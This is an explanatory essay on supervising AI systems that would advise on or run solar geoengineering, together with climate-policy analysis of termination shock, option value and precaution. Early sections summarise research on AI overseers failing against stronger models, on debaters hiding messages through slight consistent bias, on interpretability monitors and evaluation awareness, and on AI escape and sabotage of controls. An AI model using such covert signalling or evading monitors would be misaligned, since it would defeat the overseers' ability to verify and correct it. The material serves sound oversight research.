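An overseer may be able to supervise a slightly stronger AI system but not a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat oversight. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, to score each model at both roles. If E is the number of rating points by which the overseer trails its opponent in a game, its chance of winning is:

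1 / (1 + 10^(E/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an equally rated opponent, about 24% of the time if it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% of the time if it is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers then used a public ranking of chatbots to estimate how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. They also allowed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so a chain of five stages that each work 90% of the time would work only 59% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rates for the best number of stages when the final AI is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

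| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would score 50%. By these estimates, debate gives the overseer almost no useful information at this gap. The success rates fall further as the gap grows, although debate's cannot fall much below 50%.

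More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The highest-rated model that Engels and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-4o, and they used only 20 questions from each set for the debates and told the models to be deceptive, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. A government would also struggle to use such a curve, because it might not know how much more capable the proposer was than its reviewers.

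### True statements that steer the judge

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge in ways that nobody intended. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win honestly in several ways. It can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them, and it can use these choices to pursue a separate aim.

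A mathematical model demonstrates part of the problem. A debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge overrules a report only if it misses the truth by more than a set margin. The debater can make every report slightly too high to send one hidden message, or slightly too low to send another, without hurting its chances of winning. The information that gets through grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the bias. A debater that halves the bias can therefore still send the same amount of information by continuing for four times as many rounds.

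Holland and colleagues propose looking for small errors that stay in the same direction over several rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information a debater passes on, but they did not test whether that information would change a real judge's mind.

In the Sahel debate, the proposer might be right about the rain and win with accurate statements, but choose ones that also make the whole programme seem safe or inevitable. An official could then reach the correct verdict on rainfall but also become more willing to approve the plan, even though the debate was only meant to verify the rainfall claim. One precaution would be to have one group judge the facts and another decide whether to approve the plan, and to give the second group the verdict without the full transcript.

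### Facts that neither debater knows

Debate can draw out what the AI systems know or can work out, but it cannot supply a fact about the climate that nobody has observed. Suppose the Sahel dispute had depended on how clouds over West Africa would respond to a layer of particles kept in the stratosphere for 30 years. Both debaters could cite simulations, but nobody has ever maintained such a layer, so the judge would have no observations to check the simulations against.

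Much of the theory of debate assumes that an AI system is more capable than its judge because it can do more computation. Lechner and colleagues think the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not. An AI system trained on climate records might well have learned patterns that scientists missed, and debate could help reveal them. But those records come from a world without a permanent aerosol layer, and the patterns might not hold once there is one.

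A debate can still be useful if it reveals that the forecast depends on a response nobody has measured. The judge should then find the claim unsupported, even if the proposer argued better. A judge who has to choose a winner might miss this, so the rules should allow a verdict of "not established". The overseer would still have to decide what to do without the missing fact.

### Forecasting records

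Overseers who cannot check a forecast can look at the forecaster's track record. AI systems now have strong records on short-term questions. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

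These results are a good reason to take an AI system's forecasts seriously when the answer will be known within months. They are a much weaker reason to do so when the effects take decades to appear. Short-term forecasters can draw on recent news and many similar past events, while a long cooling programme would have no close precedent. A system might also predict elections and company results well without understanding monsoons.

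Another problem is that too few outcomes are available. To tell whether events that a system calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time or only 80%, an overseer needs about 64 independent forecasts with known outcomes, using twice the standard error as the threshold. A forecasting contest could supply these in a season, but a century of SAI would produce only a handful of independent outcomes for the long-term climate of the Sahel, all of them after the decision. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, because it takes about 300 forecasts without a disaster to be reasonably confident that the true risk is below 1%.

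Forecasting records are more useful for rejecting a proposer than for approving one. Before considering a plan, an overseer could ask the AI system proposing it to predict next season's rainfall in several regions, or how a small test plume will spread. If the system did badly, the overseer would have little reason to believe its predictions about the next 50 years. Doing well would be some evidence in its favor, but short-term forecasts are much easier, and a deceptive system would have every reason to make them honestly if a good record would earn it trust on the decisions it cared about.

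### Evidence from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the AI system for signs that it doubts its own claims or is trying to mislead the reviewer. As the system processes a question, it computes large sets of numbers, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers mean.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into readable text is going better. Tools that do this are the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The talk *Our Pivot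 To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes another team's similar move towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models. One study that influenced that move examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected when it was being evaluated.

For an SAI plan, such tools might reveal that the proposer presented its Sahel forecast as firm while internally representing it as doubtful, or that it recognised a practice question as a test. Either finding would be a strong reason to investigate. A clean result would be less informative, because the tools can miss things and an honest system can be wrong. If the proposer had learned the same mistaken assumption about clouds as everyone else, its internal activity might show complete confidence in a false forecast.

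### Examiners with access to the developer

Outside examiners can check what a reviewer cannot see in the plan, such as how the developer trained the AI system and how well the developer monitors it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

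The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what reviewers can achieve with access to non-public material. METR examined Anthropic's argument that one type of catastrophic risk was very low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as that review described.

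In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

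This should worry an overseer who plans to rely on a more capable successor. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to do great harm, that reassurance weakens as models improve. A system that could design a credible plan for the whole planet would probably be among the most capable available.

Examiners could compare the published results with the full log of runs to catch a proposer that reported only its favourable simulations. They could also check whether a company with investments in cooling had paid to adjust the model. They would need climate scientists to judge the simulations, since the organisations now doing this work specialise in AI. Those organisations also depend on agreements with the developers, whereas bank examiners have legal powers that a bank cannot negotiate away.

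## What can be undone and what stopping would take

Even good checks will miss some errors, so an overseer also needs to know what people could undo if a plan turned out to be wrong. Undoing stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could mean removing the particles, restoring the climate, repairing the harm to ecosystems and lives, or ending the world's dependence on the programme, and these differ greatly in difficulty.

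### Four kinds of reversibility

The particles are the easiest to remove because they fall out of the stratosphere by themselves. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) calculates that 92% would remain a month after the flights stopped, and just under half after just over eight months. At the same rate of decline, less than 1% would be left after five years.

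The climate would take longer to respond. According to *The physics of climate change* (2018), the upper ocean adjusts to a change in forcing over about six years, but the deep ocean takes about 600. Stopping stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would not restore the climate that existed before the programme. If a government began cooling at 1.5°C of warming and emissions continued for decades, the planet would warm after SAI stopped towards the level set by all the greenhouse gases then in the air, which might be 3°C.

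Some damage would be permanent, because ending a programme would not bring back people who had died in a famine or species that had gone extinct. Meyer, Bentley and colleagues (2022), in *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways*, studied more than 30,000 species in a scenario where warming passes 2°C and then declines as people remove carbon dioxide. Dangerous temperatures reached the species suddenly, but the risk fell only gradually. They did not simulate SAI, but their result suggests that wildlife may not recover as fast as temperatures fall.

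Political and economic dependence could also outlast the reasons for starting. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, call the masked warming "ecological debt". In their economic model, cooling the planet lowers the best carbon tax, which encourages more emissions and adds to the debt. Some of this happens before anyone deploys SAI, because the prospect of it raises fossil-fuel companies' value by 6.5%. That figure depends on many uncertain assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. Companies that profit from continued cooling would have reason to oppose ending it.

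### Termination shock in one equation

A simple energy-balance model shows why the warming in a termination shock would be so fast:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the extra warming since the programme stopped, and dT/dt is how fast it grows. F is the radiative forcing that the programme had masked, which returns when it stops. C is the heat capacity of the surface and upper ocean, or the heat needed to warm them by one degree. λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming.

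Suppose the programme was masking 2 watts per square metre, a little less than the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added so far, and all of that forcing returns at once. T is zero at the start, so if C is 8 watt-years per square metre per °C, the planet begins to warm at 2/8, or 0.25°C per year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the present rate of human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade. The planet would therefore begin to warm about nine times as fast as it does now.

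The warming slows as the planet gets hotter and loses more heat to space. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) uses 1.13 for λ, based on the average of many climate models. With that value, the extra warming would level off at 2/1.13, or about 1.8°C.

This version of the model overestimates the speed because it removes the particles instantly, when they would fade over a year or two, and because it leaves out the deep ocean, which would absorb some of the heat. According to the same 2024 paper, heat flows into the deep ocean at 0.74 watts per square metre for each degree by which the surface is warmer than the deep water. The table adds these two corrections in turn, treating the deep ocean's temperature as fixed for the decade.

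| Assumptions | Warming after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the forcing returns at once | 0.23°C | 0.90°C | 1.34°C |
| Particles fade gradually | 0.09°C | 0.75°C | 1.27°C |
| Particles fade and the deep ocean absorbs heat | 0.08°C | 0.64°C | 0.93°C |

In the last row, warming is fastest about two years after the stop, at roughly 0.16°C per year, which is still about six times the present rate. But the table also shows little warming in the first year, which matters a great deal for anyone trying to restart the programme.

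The model is also limited because it treats the heat capacity C as constant and uses a single global temperature. C changes over time as heat reaches deeper water, as *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) describes. Land would warm faster than the sea, which is expected to disrupt regional rainfall, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*. The same article cites a study in which species had to move almost three times as fast, on average, to stay in a suitable habitat after a sudden end to SAI as they did under moderate warming.

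Nobody can be sure how much warming a given programme would be masking. In a June 2026 article for *The Guardian*, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), four climate scientists wrote that model estimates of the cooling from the same injection vary widely, from less than 1°C to as much as 3°C after ten years. A government could therefore be wrong by a factor of three about the size of the shock if the programme stopped.

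### The case that the shock is avoidable

Parker and Irvine reject the common claim that SAI cannot be stopped once it has begun. They argue that a termination shock requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and an interruption of many months or longer, so avoiding any one of these would prevent it.

The proposed limit on cooling is based on how fast the climate responds. About half of the eventual warming from a sudden change in forcing arrives within a decade. If people would accept an extra 0.2°C of warming in that decade, they could abruptly end a programme that provided up to 0.4°C of cooling.

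A larger programme would have to end gradually. If the phase-out caused 0.2°C of warming per decade, removing each degree of cooling would take 50 years. Parker and Irvine chose this rate because it is the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario. Continuing emissions would add to this warming. If they kept warming the planet at today's rate, the total would be 0.47°C per decade, close to the 0.5°C that Parker and Irvine say is generally regarded as dangerously fast. Even a 50-year phase-out would therefore keep warming slow only if emissions had already fallen a long way.

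An accidental stop would do little harm if someone restarted the flights within a few months. SRM360 cites a simulation by Farley and colleagues in which a one-year interruption lost only about 20% of the cooling, which then recovered quickly. Parker and Irvine propose spreading hundreds of aircraft across many airfields and keeping spare ones in several countries. They assume a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The United States or China could restart the programme alone for less than 1% of its remaining output, even after a disaster that destroyed 70% of its economy. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

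They also doubt that many opponents of SAI would want to end it suddenly. People who opposed building a nuclear power plant would want the owners to close it safely, not to remove the cooling rods and cause a meltdown. And if several countries could each keep SAI going, one hostile government could not end it alone.

### War, solar storms and collapse

These safeguards work best against a local accident. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, are more concerned about disasters that would disable the main system and its backups together. They call termination shock a latent risk, one that stays dormant until another disaster activates it.

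Their clearest example is a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, which could arrive with less than a day's warning and cause widespread electrical failures for months or years. Spare aircraft in another country would be of little use if they depended on the same kinds of satellites and electronics. A nuclear war could cause similar damage, and its smoke would at first add to SAI's cooling. Survivors could then face rapid warming as the smoke and SAI particles cleared. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* likewise notes that war, a pandemic or terrorism could end human control of SAI.

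Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would restart a programme just because they could afford to. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion at a cost of at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. A government dealing with hunger and power cuts might not prioritise aircraft meant to influence the next year's climate.

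Small annual risks add up over a long programme. One model that Tang and Kemp cite puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% per year. If that figure is right and stays constant, the chance over 50 years is about 36%. Estimates of the chance of a severe solar storm in the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%, which is too wide for a precise calculation. Not every such event would end a programme, but phasing SAI out slowly to avoid the shock of a sudden stop leaves more time for a disaster to force one.

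Planning for backups could create new dangers. McKinnon argues in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that dispersed fleets and backups would require governments and companies to trust one another for decades. Spreading the work across countries would not help if one country made all the aircraft and another made all the nozzles. A country with its own backup fleet would also have a motive to sabotage the main one and take control of the world's temperature.

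Parker and Irvine can point to satellite navigation as evidence that countries will pay for backups, since Europe, China and Russia built their own systems alongside the American one. But the example doesn't show that countries would agree on when to use a backup cooling fleet. Navigation systems can all run at once without harm, whereas two full cooling fleets running at the same time would overcool the planet.

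In their economic model, Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% annual risk of termination, or about 22% over 50 years, and that nobody could restart the programme. Even so, their main calculation finds that people are better off with SAI than without it, partly because it avoids decades of damage before the debt grows large. The result can reverse if termination is much more likely and causes substantial losses even at moderate carbon levels. Tang and Kemp accept that the danger is concentrated in the largest programmes. The two sides therefore disagree less about the physics than about whether governments would keep the cooling modest and restart it after a disaster.

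### Controllability requirements

The company Stardust proposes to manage the climate risks of SAI by making the system easy to adjust, which Waxman and colleagues call controllability in their April 2026 safety proposal. They want operators to be able to measure the forcing and change its pattern within about a month, because the atmosphere's fastest responses take weeks. They judge the results over regions about 1,000 km across, since winds mix the particles over roughly that distance in a month.

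Operators would control the release in latitude bands of 20 degrees, but could not vary it by longitude within a band, because winds quickly carry the particles around the Earth. They could not protect one country without affecting others at the same latitude. They would also have to control the average forcing in each hemisphere to within 0.2 watts per square metre. An imbalance of that size between the hemispheres would move the tropical rain belt by about 0.2 degrees of latitude, according to model estimates.

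The table shows what the main requirements would help people undo.

| Requirement | What people could undo | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual ramp-up, starting with a negligible forcing | A faulty release method, before it affected the climate | Regional effects too weak to detect at that scale |
| Changes to the pattern within a month | An imbalance between the hemispheres, before it lasted for years | Harm from any drought it had already caused |
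| Forcing that falls by about 63% in a year and nearly disappears in five | The presence of the particles | The masked warming, which would return |
| Gradual phase-down over years to a decade | A small amount of cooling, without a shock | Greenhouse gases and dependence on the programme |

With monthly adjustments, operators could increase the number of particles quickly but reduce it only slowly. After a month without any flights, 92% of the old particles would still be there, so the effects of a mistaken increase would last much longer than a month.

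The phase-down requirement looks too weak for a large programme. At Parker and Irvine's rate, removing only 0.2°C of cooling would take a decade. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) treats a five-year phase-out as a rapid cessation. A system that met Stardust's requirement could still cause dangerous warming if its operators phased it down as fast as the requirement allows.

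During ramp-up, people could stop without causing a shock while the cooling is below about 0.4°C, so this is the best time to look for harm. But the effects on rainfall are also hardest to tell from natural variability at this stage, so a successful pilot would be weak evidence that the monsoon was safe.

### Supervising an AI operator

Suppose an AI system decides each month how much aerosol to release in each of seven latitude bands, as Quan and colleagues' neural network did in simulation. A person could read the seven numbers in a minute. In a few days, a team could check that the numbers were within approved limits, that the aircraft had released the right amounts, and that the measured forcing matched the previous forecast.

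The team could not tell in a month whether the new pattern was good for the climate. Its effects on rainfall might take decades to detect, and by then the operator would have made hundreds of further changes. Asking officials to approve every change would not solve this, because a 50-year programme would need 600 monthly approvals, and officials who had approved the first 300 without trouble might stop looking closely.

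Overseers should limit the total change over a year as well as the change each month. An operator that raised the injections by 2% a month would increase them by 27% in a year without making a large change in any month. Overseers should also compare the strategy with forecasts from independent climate models before renewing it.

Overseers should ask whether monthly decisions are worth the trouble. Kravitz and colleagues' feedback controller kept global temperatures close to their targets with only one adjustment a year. But Tang and Kemp cite research suggesting that after a large volcanic eruption, operators should cut a large programme within weeks and might need to increase injections in the opposite hemisphere. People could approve rules for such a response in advance, so the AI would not have to invent one.

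Disconnecting the AI and stopping the injections should be separate commands. An off switch is a natural safeguard for an AI system, but one that also grounded the aircraft could be the most dangerous control, because it would begin a termination shock if nobody restarted the flights within months. With separate commands, overseers who lost confidence in the AI could disconnect it while the aircraft continued with the last pattern people had approved. A human team using a simple controller could then take over.

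An immediate halt would still be right in some cases. Early in a programme, the particles would be masking too little warming for a halt to cause a shock. Later, they might be destroying the ozone layer so quickly that a pause would be safer than continuing. The particles would disappear slowly, so people would have a few months to decide whether to resume, perhaps with a different material. The rules for stopping should therefore change as the programme grows.

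Whoever could prevent a restart would have enormous power. Tang and Kemp point out that an insider could carry out a cyberattack, as a disgruntled former employee did in Maroochy, Australia, in 2000. Spreading hundreds of aircraft across dozens of airfields would offer little protection if the same AI system controlled them all. At least one backup fleet would need separate software and staff who could run it without the AI or its developer. Otherwise, fear of termination shock could lead people to keep using a system they no longer trusted.

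Outsiders might also try to stop the cooling. *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) discusses counter-geoengineering, in which a country neutralises the particles or adds a warming agent to offset them. The threat might deter a country from starting SAI alone, but it could also destabilise international politics. If many countries could resume the injections, however, no single country could end them. This would guard against a reckless stop, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that it could also leave poor countries unable to end a programme that was harming them.

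### What a tested exit plan would contain

A plan for stopping solar geoengineering has to address the greenhouse gases as well as the aircraft. Parker and Irvine cite Kruger's argument that nobody should deploy solar geoengineering without very large-scale carbon removal, and that the cost of removal should count as part of the cost of cooling.

In Hartzmark and Shue's simplified climate model, if carbon dioxide were at 500 parts per million, reducing the underlying warming by 1°C would require lowering that level by about 130 parts per million. People would have to remove about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 25 years of today's emissions, in addition to offsetting whatever they were still emitting. Waxman and colleagues put the present capacity of newer methods, such as capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air, at about 100,000 tonnes per year, which is roughly one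 400,000th of what the world emits.

Hartzmark and Shue find that a breakthrough making carbon removal cheap would lower the price of carbon and encourage new emissions, which could cancel out much of the benefit. The plan should therefore set limits on emissions as well as targets for removal, and specify who will pay for both. It should also link each reduction in cooling to a measured fall in greenhouse gases and cap the rate of warming that operators may allow.

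Governments could test other parts of the plan directly. During ramp-up, they could ground the main fleet for a month without notice and see whether the backup fleet took over. This would reduce cooling only slightly. They could disconnect the AI operator and have people run the system for a season. Engineers could check whether the aircraft and control centres would work without satellites or the public power grid. The plan should also include money for people who lose harvests or homes during the phase-out, since people who expect no help would have good reason to resist the phase-out.

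Nobody could rehearse the whole phase-out, because removing even one degree of cooling would take about 50 years at Parker and Irvine's rate. Most of the officials who approved the plan would have left office long before the phase-out ended. Until carbon removal is available on the necessary scale, a government would have to limit the cooling to about 0.4°C to keep an abrupt stop tolerable. It would be wise to aim for less, because climate models disagree so widely about the effect of the same injection.

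## Rules for deciding when a mistake cannot be undone

A government may have to decide on a cooling plan before anyone can confirm that the plan is sound, knowing that a mistake would be hard to undo. It can act, refuse or wait. Economists have worked out how to value waiting, lawyers disagree about what precaution requires, and AI researchers have written formulas to steer automated systems away from large or irreversible effects.

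### The value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. A government can develop a preserved area later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. If the government expects to learn more, it should therefore develop the area only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the option to preserve it. This holds even for a government that does not mind risk, because the gain comes from being able to use the new information.

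Suppose a cooling plan has an 80% chance of being sound. Compared with never deploying, it is worth +10 if it is sound and −40 if it is not. The expected value of deploying now is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0

On average, deploying is no better than refusing. Now suppose the government can wait ten years, after which it will know whether the plan is sound. The delay costs 3 if the plan goes ahead, so a sound plan is then worth 7. The government deploys a sound plan and drops an unsound one, so waiting is worth:

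0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6

If nobody can learn anything without deploying, the chance of success is still 80% after ten years. Deploying then is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 43, or −3, so the government would refuse and end up with 0, having gained nothing by waiting.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) falls somewhere between these cases. Reflective's research programme could greatly reduce uncertainty about cooling per tonne, but not about the effect on the monsoon. Waiting could therefore be worth a large part of the 5.6 if the 20% chance of failure comes mostly from the amount of cooling, but it is worth little if that chance comes mostly from the monsoon. A government that postpones a decision should be able to say what it expects to learn by waiting.

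Deploying at once can be better than waiting, even when waiting would reveal whether the programme would work. If people could limit the loss to 5 by stopping a failed programme early, deploying at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7. With these odds, waiting is better only if the loss from failure would be more than 12. With the original loss of 40, a government that was already more than 93% sure of the plan should also deploy at once, because it would lose more from the delay than it would gain from the information.

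### When an AI system's advice is the only new information

Suppose the ten years bring no new observations, only the verdict of an AI system that judges the plan sound or unsound. Let *a* be its accuracy, the probability that it judges correctly, and assume that this is the same for sound and unsound plans. If the government deploys only after a favourable verdict, the advice is worth:

0.8 × a × 7 − 0.2 × (1 − a) × 43 = 14.2a − 8.6

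| Accuracy of the advice | Value of following it | Chance that an endorsed plan is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.1 | 14.3% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 9.7% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 4.2 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 5.5 | 0.3% |

Below about 61% accuracy, the government would do better to ignore the advice and refuse the plan.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, though, because endorsing an unsound plan loses 43, while rejecting a sound one forfeits only 7. An AI system that endorsed every plan would be right 80% of the time here, but following it would be worth −3, the same as deploying after ten years with no information. Even a system that recognised every sound plan would have to catch at least 35% of the unsound ones before its advice was worth following.

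That second rate is the one a government is least likely to know. Measuring it would require a set of planetary interventions that had failed, and there are none. Failed plans in climate simulations are a partial substitute, but they include only the kinds of failure the simulation can represent.

The calculation also assumes that the advice adds new information. If the proposer supplied the original 80% estimate, a second opinion from the same system, based on the same data, should hardly change it.

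### What ten years of delay would cost

Warming is hard to reverse too, so a government that waits is also taking a risk. In September 2026, the United Nations said the world would miss its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot* (2026), this was the first time a UN agency had said so unambiguously.

*Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) compared an SAI programme starting in 2035 with one starting in 2045. Both aim for the same global temperature, about 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels, under moderate emissions. The researchers had accidentally run the later programme at a slightly lower target than planned, so they estimated the matching 2035 results by blending two other sets of simulations.

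Between 2055 and 2069, the two simulated worlds had similar surface temperatures, rainfall and Arctic summer sea ice. But the later programme needed about 20% more sulfur dioxide per year, even after the temperatures matched, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay. It would therefore need more aircraft, heat the stratosphere more and cause more acid rain. The total injected by 2070 was about the same for both, since the later programme had run for ten fewer years.

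Some losses were permanent. The area of permafrost recovered after the late start, but at least 450 million tonnes of carbon had escaped from the thawed soil and did not return. If all of it became carbon dioxide, it would equal only about two weeks of today's emissions. Any Antarctic ice that melted during the delay would also be gone.

Starting the sulfate injections later kept Antarctic ozone from falling as low, but the start date made no noticeable difference to ozone in the long run. Sulfate particles speed up the destruction of ozone by chlorine and bromine, which are slowly declining because governments banned the chemicals that release them. Both programmes set Antarctic ozone back to its level ten years before the start, so it fell to its 2025 level in the programme that began in 2035 and to its healthier 2035 level in the one that began in 2045.

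These results suggest that ten years of delay would do modest lasting damage, but they don't include the harm to people and wildlife in the meantime. At the present rate, ten years adds about 0.27°C of warming. Brody and colleagues used a single climate model, and they warn that it may not properly represent tipping points, which are changes that continue after the warming that triggered them has gone.

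The effects of a short delay are also a poor guide to those of a long one. In one paper's simulations, the ocean circulation that carries heat north through the Atlantic recovered fully after the intervention started late. The same paper cites another study, with high emissions and a delay of at least sixty years, in which the circulation did not recover. A government that postponed the decision by ten years six times could therefore cause far more than six times the harm of a single ten-year delay.

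### The argument that precaution means non-use

The precautionary principle is a legal rule for activities that may cause serious harm when the science is uncertain. In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a specialist in sustainability law, and an international group of co-authors published an article about it in the journal *Earth System Governance*. They conclude that precaution requires states not to develop solar radiation modification (SRM) at all. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises the article. Wewerinke-Singh also led the writing of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), a blog post that gives more of the legal reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

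1. SRM could cause serious and partly irreversible harm, and nobody can reliably predict how much.
2. Precaution restrains such an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. The people who want to develop the technology have to supply that evidence.
4. Nobody can obtain the evidence safely, because any programme capable of providing it would impose the risks it was meant to assess.
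5. States should therefore not develop SRM, test it outdoors or deploy it, although ordinary research on the atmosphere and climate can continue.

The second premise rests on advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024 and the International Court of Justice in July 2025. Both opinions link precaution to the care that states must take to prevent environmental harm. The third premise has narrower support because it relies on a regional court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which reversed the burden of proof in environmental cases.

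A burden of proof can change the decision even when the numbers stay the same. In the example above, a plan endorsed by a 90% accurate AI system still has a 2.7% chance of being unsound, but is worth deploying on average. A government that refused any plan with more than a 1% chance of failure would reject it, and would need advice that was at least 96% accurate to approve it.

The fourth premise is strong for regional rainfall, since a detectable change would take decades of cooling on a vast scale, but weak for other claims. Laboratories can test whether particles are toxic, and releasing a few kilograms does not impose the risks of a global programme. Ruling out small experiments as well requires a further premise, that research makes deployment more likely. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors believe this, and warn that research funding builds momentum and narrows later choices.

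### UNEP's working paper and the defenders of research

Much of the argument responds to a working paper on SRM that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published in May 2026. De Richter posted its summary of findings to a geoengineering mailing list (*UNEP*, 2026). UNEP found that current science does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change and that the proposed methods are not ready for deployment. But it wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis", and recommended limited, transparent research under globally coordinated oversight.

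Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors say the paper contains four misconceptions that have recurred in major assessments for a decade. One is that more research can solve problems that are not gaps in knowledge. Better models of particles will not settle who controls the planet's temperature, or what happens to the people who are harmed. They point out that UNEP itself describes field experiments as too limited to resolve the global effects.

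In *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener defend a method that compares the risks of several policies, including political risks such as conflict and failed governance. They argue, fairly, that refusing to study those risks would not make them disappear. Researchers can help a government decide by estimating how likely a conflict is and who would suffer, but they cannot supply an institution that people trust to run the programme.

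A second alleged misconception is that calls for restriction silence debate. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors reply that these calls have enlivened it, and that bans on biological and chemical weapons did not stop progress in biology or chemistry. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, Josh Horton, a policy consultant at the University of Chicago, agrees with UNEP that some supporters of non-use want to suppress research as well as deployment. A rule against public funding and outdoor experiments would still allow debate, but it would limit the new evidence available to inform it.

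A third objection is that people can be given a part in discussions instead of the power to decide. Those who attend a consultation may still have no way to stop an experiment near their homes. Borsuk and colleagues reply that a systematic comparison of risks helps identify who should be in the room. That is useful but does not answer the objection, which is about authorisation and would hold even if every forecast were correct.

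Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors say that UNEP treats the precautionary principle as permission to experiment, when its purpose is to restrain.

Some defenders of research object to UNEP's paper from the other direction. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, distinguishes insufficient evidence from disqualifying evidence. Saying that nobody has shown SRM to be safe enough to deploy leaves the question open, while saying that the evidence does not support its viability sounds conclusive. Quagraine fears that if the public heard the second message, African scientists would lose their funding and researchers in richer countries would carry on without them. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an organisation working on SRM governance, adds that viability is partly a political judgement, which science alone cannot settle.

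### Whether refusing is a safe default

Both sides put emission cuts first, and neither thinks SRM is ready to deploy. They disagree about whether the precautionary test should include the danger of warming *without* SRM.

In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement post, Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors reject weighing one speculative risk against another. They treat the dangers of warming as a reason to cut emissions rather than to try a second intervention in the climate.

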